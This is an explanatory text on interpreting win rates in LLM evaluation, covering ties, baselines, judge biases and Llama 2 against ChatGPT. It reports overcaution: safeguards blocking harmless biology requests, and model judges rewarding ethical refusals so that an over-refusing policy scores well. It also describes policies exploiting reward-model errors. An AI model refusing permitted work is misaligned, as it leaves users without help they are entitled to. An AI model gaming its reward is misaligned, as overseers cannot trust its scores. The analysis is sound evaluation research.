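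Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic's initial safeguards blocked too many harmless biology requests, so in August the company cut the number of blocks by about 85%. It kept the restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic still has separate Fable and Mythos versions in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

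## How to read win rates against a baseline

Researchers usually use a win rate to support the claim that one training method beats another. They give the same prompts to the trained model and to a fixed baseline model, show each pair of responses to a judge, and report how often the judge prefers the trained model's response. The judge may be a person, a reward model or another language model. The win rate depends on the baseline, the judge and the prompts as well as on the trained model.

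### Ties and margins of error

Suppose that a model wins on 40 of 100 prompts, ties on 40 and loses on 20. Its win rate depends on how the researchers count the ties:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count only wins | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Count a tie as half a win | (40 + 20) / 100 | 60% |
| Drop the ties | 40 / (40 + 20) | 67% |

All three ways of handling ties are in use. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as half a win. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) leaves ties out of a chart of GPT-4's verdicts on Meta's chat models.

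Two equally good models each score 50% if ties count as half a win or are excluded. If only wins count and 40% of the prompts end in ties, each scores 30%, which looks like a defeat. Excluding ties can make a tiny difference look large. A model with 5 wins, 94 ties and 1 loss would score 83% with ties excluded, compared with 52% if each tie counted as half a win.

The number of prompts determines how much of a win rate could be luck. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts without ties, the 95% margin of error is about

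$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Touvron and colleagues compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. A 60% win rate would have a margin of error of about 4 points on the helpfulness prompts and 2.4 points on the safety prompts. Many safety experiments use far fewer prompts. Wachi and colleagues used 83 red-teaming prompts in their tests. With that many prompts, a 60% win rate would have a margin of error of 10.5 points, so the model might be no safer than the baseline.

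The way ties are counted also changes the margin of error. With 40% wins, 40% ties and 20% losses on 584 prompts, the margin is 3 points if ties count as half a win. If the researchers drop the ties, only about 350 prompts remain and the margin grows to 4.9 points.

Telling two trained models apart takes more prompts than comparing one of them with the baseline. If both beat the baseline on a prompt, that prompt doesn't help to rank them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the better model wins 55% of the prompts on which the two models get different verdicts against the baseline, the test needs 617 such prompts. That meant about 1,012 prompts in total with the most informative baseline they tried, and 1,372 with the least informative. Arena-Hard-v2.0, the benchmark they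 were studying, has 750 prompts. If the better model wins 60% of the differing prompts, 251 to 341 prompts in total are enough, depending on the baseline.

These margins cover only the variation that comes from which prompts are in the test. If a judge favours long answers, adding prompts will narrow the margin but won't remove the bias. The margins also leave out differences between training runs, which can be as large as the improvement a paper reports.

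### Converting Elo ratings

Some papers report Elo ratings instead of win rates. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the usual conversion. If model A's rating is $\Delta$ points higher than model B's, its expected win rate is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

Safe RLHF's gain of 244.91 Elo points in helpfulness, with GPT-4 as judge, corresponds to a win rate of about 80% against Alpaca-7B. Gains of 100, 200 and 400 points correspond to win rates of 64%, 76% and 91%. Elo scores use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with about 174 Elo points to one point of reward.

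A win rate converted from Elo ratings is a prediction. The ratings summarise comparisons among several models, and the formula assumes that one number per model is enough to explain all those comparisons. If judges' preferences don't fit on a single scale, the actual win rate between two models can differ from the predicted one.

### How often, but not by how much

A win rate measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to the baseline's, not how much better they are. If a new model writes slightly clearer answers than the baseline on 90 prompts out of 100 but gives instructions that could get someone hurt on the other ten, its win rate is 90%. This may not matter much for ordinary writing tasks, but the most serious safety failures are rare, so they barely affect a win rate.

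A win rate counts slight and clear wins the same, even when judges distinguish between them. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments, judges chose among five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win. Using all five verdicts also reduces the number of prompts a test needs. With a baseline of average informativeness, detecting the small difference above would take about 930 prompts instead of 1,143.

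### Why two win rates don't describe one model

Papers on helpfulness and harmlessness often report a win rate for each. Suppose that both are 60%. It is tempting to conclude that the model beats the baseline on both objectives for 60% of prompts, but the two sets of wins may barely overlap. Without ties, all three of these models have the same pair of win rates:

| Model | Wins on both | Only more helpful | Only more harmless | Loses on both |
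|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| B | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

Model A beats the baseline on both objectives for most prompts and loses on both for the rest. Model C wins on one objective and loses on the other for 80% of prompts. It might answer some risky requests in full, which wins on helpfulness, and refuse others, which wins on harmlessness. Model B's results are what one would expect if wins on the two objectives were independent.

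In general, if the win rates are $H$ and $S$, the share of prompts on which the model wins on both lies between

$$\max(0,\; H + S - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(H,\, S)$$

The two win rates would have to add up to 150% to guarantee that the model wins on both for at least half the prompts.

Average scores have the same weakness, as the mix of refusals and full answers showed. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by asking both questions about every response and reporting all four columns of the table. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues came close to this by counting a response as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both scores. When the helpfulness and safety prompts are different sets, as they were for Llama 2, there is no overlap to report.

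### What the baseline contributes

The easiest way to get a high win rate is to choose a weak baseline. For harmlessness, a simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that every response is either harmful or harmless, that the judge always prefers the harmless one, and that the judge calls a tie when the two are alike. If the baseline is harmful on a share $b$ of prompts, the trained model is harmful on a share $m$, and ties count as half, then

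$$\text{Harmlessness win rate} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b - m}{2}$$

The win rate depends only on the gap between the two rates of harm, so very different models can get the same figure:

| Baseline's harmful responses | Trained model's harmful responses | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 53% | 33% | 60% |
| 20% | 0% | 60% |

The first model is harmful most of the time and the third never is. A harmlessness win rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of responses are harmless. Finding that percentage requires labeling each response as safe or unsafe.

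The second row uses roughly the rate of harm that Dai and colleagues' annotators found in Alpaca-7B. A model that was harmful on 5% of prompts would have a win rate of 74% against that baseline and 50% against a baseline as safe as itself. Once the baseline is nearly harmless, most pairs contain two harmless responses, and a judge who has to choose will use some other criterion, such as a politer tone or an extra warning.

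Helpfulness win rates have the same weakness. A baseline that refuses too many requests will lose to almost any model that answers them.

A baseline can also be too strong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline for ranking the others on Arena-Hard-v2.0. They compared each ranking with one based on every pairing of the models, which took 173,250 comparisons for each of five judges. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the baseline put about 98% of model pairs in the same order as the full ranking. That fell to 91% when the baseline was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models. Agreement with human votes was much lower for every baseline, averaging about 74% of pairs, and o3 was again the worst, at about 66%.

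When o3 was the baseline, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compare. A very weak baseline has the opposite problem, because every model beats it on too many prompts. The researchers found that the choice of baseline affected the rankings about as much as the choice of judge, and they recommend using a middling model as the baseline for leaderboards.

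When there are only a few models, or there is a natural baseline, they advise comparing the models directly. This applies to most questions about multi-objective training. To test whether two reward signals are better than one, the natural baseline is a policy trained from the same starting model with a single reward. Beating the starting model shows that training helped, but not that keeping the rewards separate did.

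### How judges distort the result

#### Length

Judges tend to prefer longer responses. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from the public voting site Chatbot Arena. Responses one standard deviation longer won about 11 percentage points more often with human users, 6 points more often with GPT-4o as judge, and 14 points more often with Llama 3 70B. These figures control for refusals and for how closely the response resembled the prompt, but they don't measure bias alone, because longer answers may also be more complete.

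*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations by pairing a response with a version padded with words that add nothing, and a complete response with a truncated one. A judge that scores only quality should prefer the complete response to the truncated one, but should not prefer the padded response to the original. All four judges could assess completeness, choosing the complete response in at least 88% of cases. But three also favoured the padding, with scores of +0.24, +0.40 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. The fourth, Claude, slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12).

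Reward models differ in whether they favor concise or verbose answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether they could pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from a pair in which one solution was concise and the other verbose. DeBERTa, an older model, was right 50% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 84% when it was verbose. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. Among these, AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest gap, scoring 81% when the correct solution was concise and 56% when it was verbose.

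A preference for longer answers can seriously harm safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares answers to medical cases and finds that the winning answers were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with the qualities most important for safety. The association held for both short and long case descriptions.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the usual correction for response length in AlpacaEval, which compares each model with a fixed baseline. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two responses. It then calculates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal.

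Suppose a model wins 65% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.62, and the regression attributes 0.4 of that 0.62 to length. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.22, or a win rate of about 55%. The adjustment removes about two-thirds of the model's lead over 50%.

The correction makes automatic rankings agree better with human ones. Xu and colleagues found that it raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 95.0% for 20 models. Researchers can also avoid the regression by choosing baseline responses of similar length, as *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes.

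Both remedies need care when refusals are involved, because refusals are usually short. If better training replaces needless refusals with useful answers, responses will get longer, and a length correction might remove part of a real improvement. It is safest to report both the raw and corrected win rates, along with the average response lengths.

#### Order

When a language model judges two responses, the order in which it reads them can decide the result. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge one another's responses to 194 prompts, with every pair shown in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The judges chose the first response about 78% of the time.

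The Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, more than unreliable judgement alone could easily produce. If a judge picks the response it considers better with probability $p$ each time, independently of the order, it will contradict itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. A judge that ignored the content and chose the first response 88% of the time would reverse its verdicts about as often as Gemma did. Qwen, the most consistent judge, still reversed 42.1%.

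All the judges were open-weight models from 2024, and current ones may be less sensitive to order. Stronger judges could already be much less affected: when Xu and colleagues compared three models at a time, order influenced at least one comparison on over 96% of prompts with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, but on far fewer with the stronger GPT-4-Turbo.

Showing each pair once in a random order, as Touvron and colleagues did with GPT-4, prevents either model from gaining a systematic advantage. Showing each pair in both orders is better, because it also exposes inconsistent verdicts. Counting these as ties pulls the win rate towards 50%. For example, if the judge reverses its verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order changes, and prefers the trained model on 70% of the others, the overall win rate is only 59%. A modest win rate can therefore mean either that the models are similar or that the judge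 is inconsistent.

#### The judge's own family

Awuni and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to find out whether judges favour models from their own family. A simple comparison is misleading here. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses 16 percentage points more support than it gave the other families' responses, but about half of that gap arose because Qwen's responses were the strongest overall. The researchers therefore kept the responses fixed and changed the judge. This table shows the average share of the vote that each family received, with ties counted as half:

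| Family of the responses | From its own family's judge | From the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |

Every model family did better when the judge came from the same family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points, even though no judge assessed its own responses. The overall effect was 6.7 points, whereas the median gap between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.09 points.

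Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Responses from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as those from other families. Allowing for predictability reduced the family effect by 61% in the researchers' statistical model, though this doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. The researchers also had people label a sample of the pairs without knowing which model had written each response. Allowing for those labels left the effect almost unchanged, so the preference wasn't simply due to better answers.

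Other results are more mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own responses, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. It finds no family preference in Llama or Mistral judges, and Llama also showed the smallest family preference in Awuni and colleagues' experiment. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference on Arena-Hard ranging from −38% to +90%, depending on the judge, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

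A judge's preference for its own model family matters less when both policies come from the same starting model, as in most comparisons of training methods. A Qwen judge, for example, would not obviously favor one fine-tuned Qwen policy over another. The preference matters more when a paper compares its own model with somebody else's.

#### Preferences that go round in circles

If model A beats the baseline more often than model B does, inferring that A would beat B requires transitive preferences, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

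The request for a colleague's email address shows how this could fail. A judge might prefer the full answer to the partial one, and the partial answer to the refusal, because each is more useful. But when comparing the full answer with the refusal, the same judge might notice how much the full answer could help a stalker and choose the refusal. Each choice is defensible, but there is no way to rank the three responses that fits all of them.

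Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles on AlpacaEval. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, cycles occurred on 4% to 8% of prompts, depending on the three models compared. They were most common when the models were similar in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, they occurred on 21% to 23% of prompts. Order effects caused some of the cycles, but others remained on prompts where GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts didn't depend on the order of the responses.

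The cycles largely cancelled out over the whole test, so the researchers found no three models that beat one another in a circle overall. But the win rates were still not fully consistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level with each other, yet GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

Small discrepancies like this can reorder closely matched models. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every model with every other gave a more reliable ranking. The number of comparisons grows quickly as models are added, so they propose a tournament that pairs each new model with opponents of similar strength. Adding a model to a list of 20 would then take about five matches instead of 20.

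With two training methods, researchers can easily compare the policies directly instead of inferring the result from each one's win rate against a third model.

#### Refusals

The distortion most relevant to helpfulness and harmlessness concerns refusals. Pasch used the Chatbot Arena votes to compare human users with two model judges on the same pairs of responses. An ethical refusal declines a request because it might be harmful or wrong. The last column is calculated from the other three:

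| Response | Judge | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | Users | 8% | 41% | 51% | 28.5% |
| Ethical refusal | GPT-4o | 31% | 19% | 50% | 40.5% |
| Ethical refusal | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 15% | 58% | 34.5% |
| Ordinary answer | Users | 36% | 31% | 33% | 51.5% |
| Ordinary answer | GPT-4o | 46% | 9% | 44% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary answer | Llama 3 70B | 50% | 3% | 47% | 51.5% |

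GPT-4o chose an ethical refusal nearly four times as often as users did. Part of the gap arises because the model judges declared far fewer ties than users did for every kind of response. Counting each tie as half a win shrinks the gap to 12 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama.

Even after allowing for length and for what the other model did, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 points with users, but by 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. Technical refusals, such as saying that the model has no access to live data, lowered it by about 20 points with both users and GPT-4o. GPT-4o was therefore more lenient than users specifically towards ethical refusals. Pasch suggests that safety training has taught model judges to regard such refusals as good behaviour.

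A policy that refuses too much can therefore look better in an automatic test than it would to its users. But users' votes don't settle whether a refusal was right either, because someone who wants instructions for a crime will probably vote against even a justified refusal. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), a related analysis of the same site, found that users were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive, for example because it involved illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request.

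Votes may also differ from what people do. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether users continued a conversation after a refusal. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in the two cases, using logs of real conversations with 15 models. He had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, with the largest effect for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

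This method assumes that the refused and answered requests are otherwise the same, but small differences in wording could matter. The results still suggest that the harm done by a refusal depends on who is using the model, which a win rate against a fixed baseline can't measure.

### Llama 2 against ChatGPT

In 2023, Touvron and colleagues at Meta compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT using several judges. During development, they measured Llama 2's win rate using Meta's own helpfulness and safety reward models as judges. By that measure, Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT on both objectives after the third round of RLHF.

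The researchers recognised that these judges might be biased towards a model trained to score well with them, so they repeated the final comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2's win rates were lower, though still above 60% for the latest version. The researchers reasonably considered GPT-4 more neutral, but it could have been biased towards ChatGPT, since both models come from OpenAI. The true win rate may lie between the two results.

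Human raters found the models even closer. On a set of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it lost 32.5%. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of about 52%, and dropping ties gives 53%. The two models were therefore nearly level, although the 36% alone could suggest that Llama 2 had lost.

These three sets of figures don't isolate the effect of the judge, because the human raters and the two automatic judges saw different prompts. The human raters' prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, and the raters agreed less about closely matched models than about clear winners. In the safety comparisons, Touvron and colleagues warn that their content standards were probably biased towards Llama 2. Meta had trained Llama 2 to follow much the same standards, while other companies had trained their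 models to follow different ones.

### Scoring a policy with its own training reward

Using the training reward as the judge causes a more general problem, which affects average scores as well as win rates. Liu and colleagues evaluated GD²PO with its training reward, and they avoided the difficulties with ties and baselines by reporting average scores, but those scores still have this problem.

A reward model's score for a response is $r = q + e$, where $q$ is the response's true quality and $e$ is the model's error. Training favours responses with a high $r$, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. If the same model then judges the trained model's responses, it repeats its errors, and they count as improvement.

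Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an error, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 each. If someone samples four responses to every prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, its score is on average 1.46 points higher than that of a random response, but its true quality is only 0.73 points higher. A second judge with unrelated errors would therefore find half the improvement that the first judge found.

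Reinforcement learning can do worse than this because it can move the policy towards kinds of response that the reward model has never seen and badly overrates, instead of only choosing among existing responses. In Bai and colleagues' experiment with two reward models, the scores diverged only after about 150,000 samples, so the problem may be small in a short or cautious training run. Touvron and colleagues checked Llama 2 against a more general reward model trained on other data and found no sign of the problem.

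All the methods in the GD²PO comparison trained on the same rewards, so each could exploit errors in them. The resulting exaggeration cancels out only if every method exploits the errors equally. A method that learns faster, or moves further from the starting model, will usually gain more real quality and also exploit more of the errors, so its lead will look bigger than it is. New test prompts don't solve this, because the errors are in the reward model.

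Computing win rates with a different reward model from the one used in training is better, but the two models' errors may still be correlated. For example, two reward models trained on HH-RLHF could both give a higher score to an incompetent reply to a risky request. Even a few hundred human judgements would make the result much more convincing.

### What a sound comparison reports

Someone reading a claim that a multi-objective method beats single-objective RLHF should be able to find:

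- **The baseline:** which model it is, and how often it is harmful or refuses harmless requests.
- **The prompts:** how many there are, where they come from, and what share of them is risky.
- **The judge:** who or what it is, whether it had any part in training, whether it belongs to the same family as either model, and how often reversing the order changed its verdict.
- **Ties:** the numbers of wins, ties and losses, so that readers can apply any convention.
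- **Margins:** the margin of error, and how much the results vary between training runs.
- **Length:** the average length of each model's responses, and the win rate with and without a correction.
- **Both objectives for each prompt:** how often the model wins on both, on only one, and on neither.
- **Absolute rates:** the share of harmful responses to risky prompts and the share of refusals to harmless ones.
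- **A fair rival:** a single-reward policy with the same starting model, data and computing budget, and with as much effort spent on tuning it. If the researchers tried ten settings for their own method, they should have tried about ten mixtures or weights for the rival as well.
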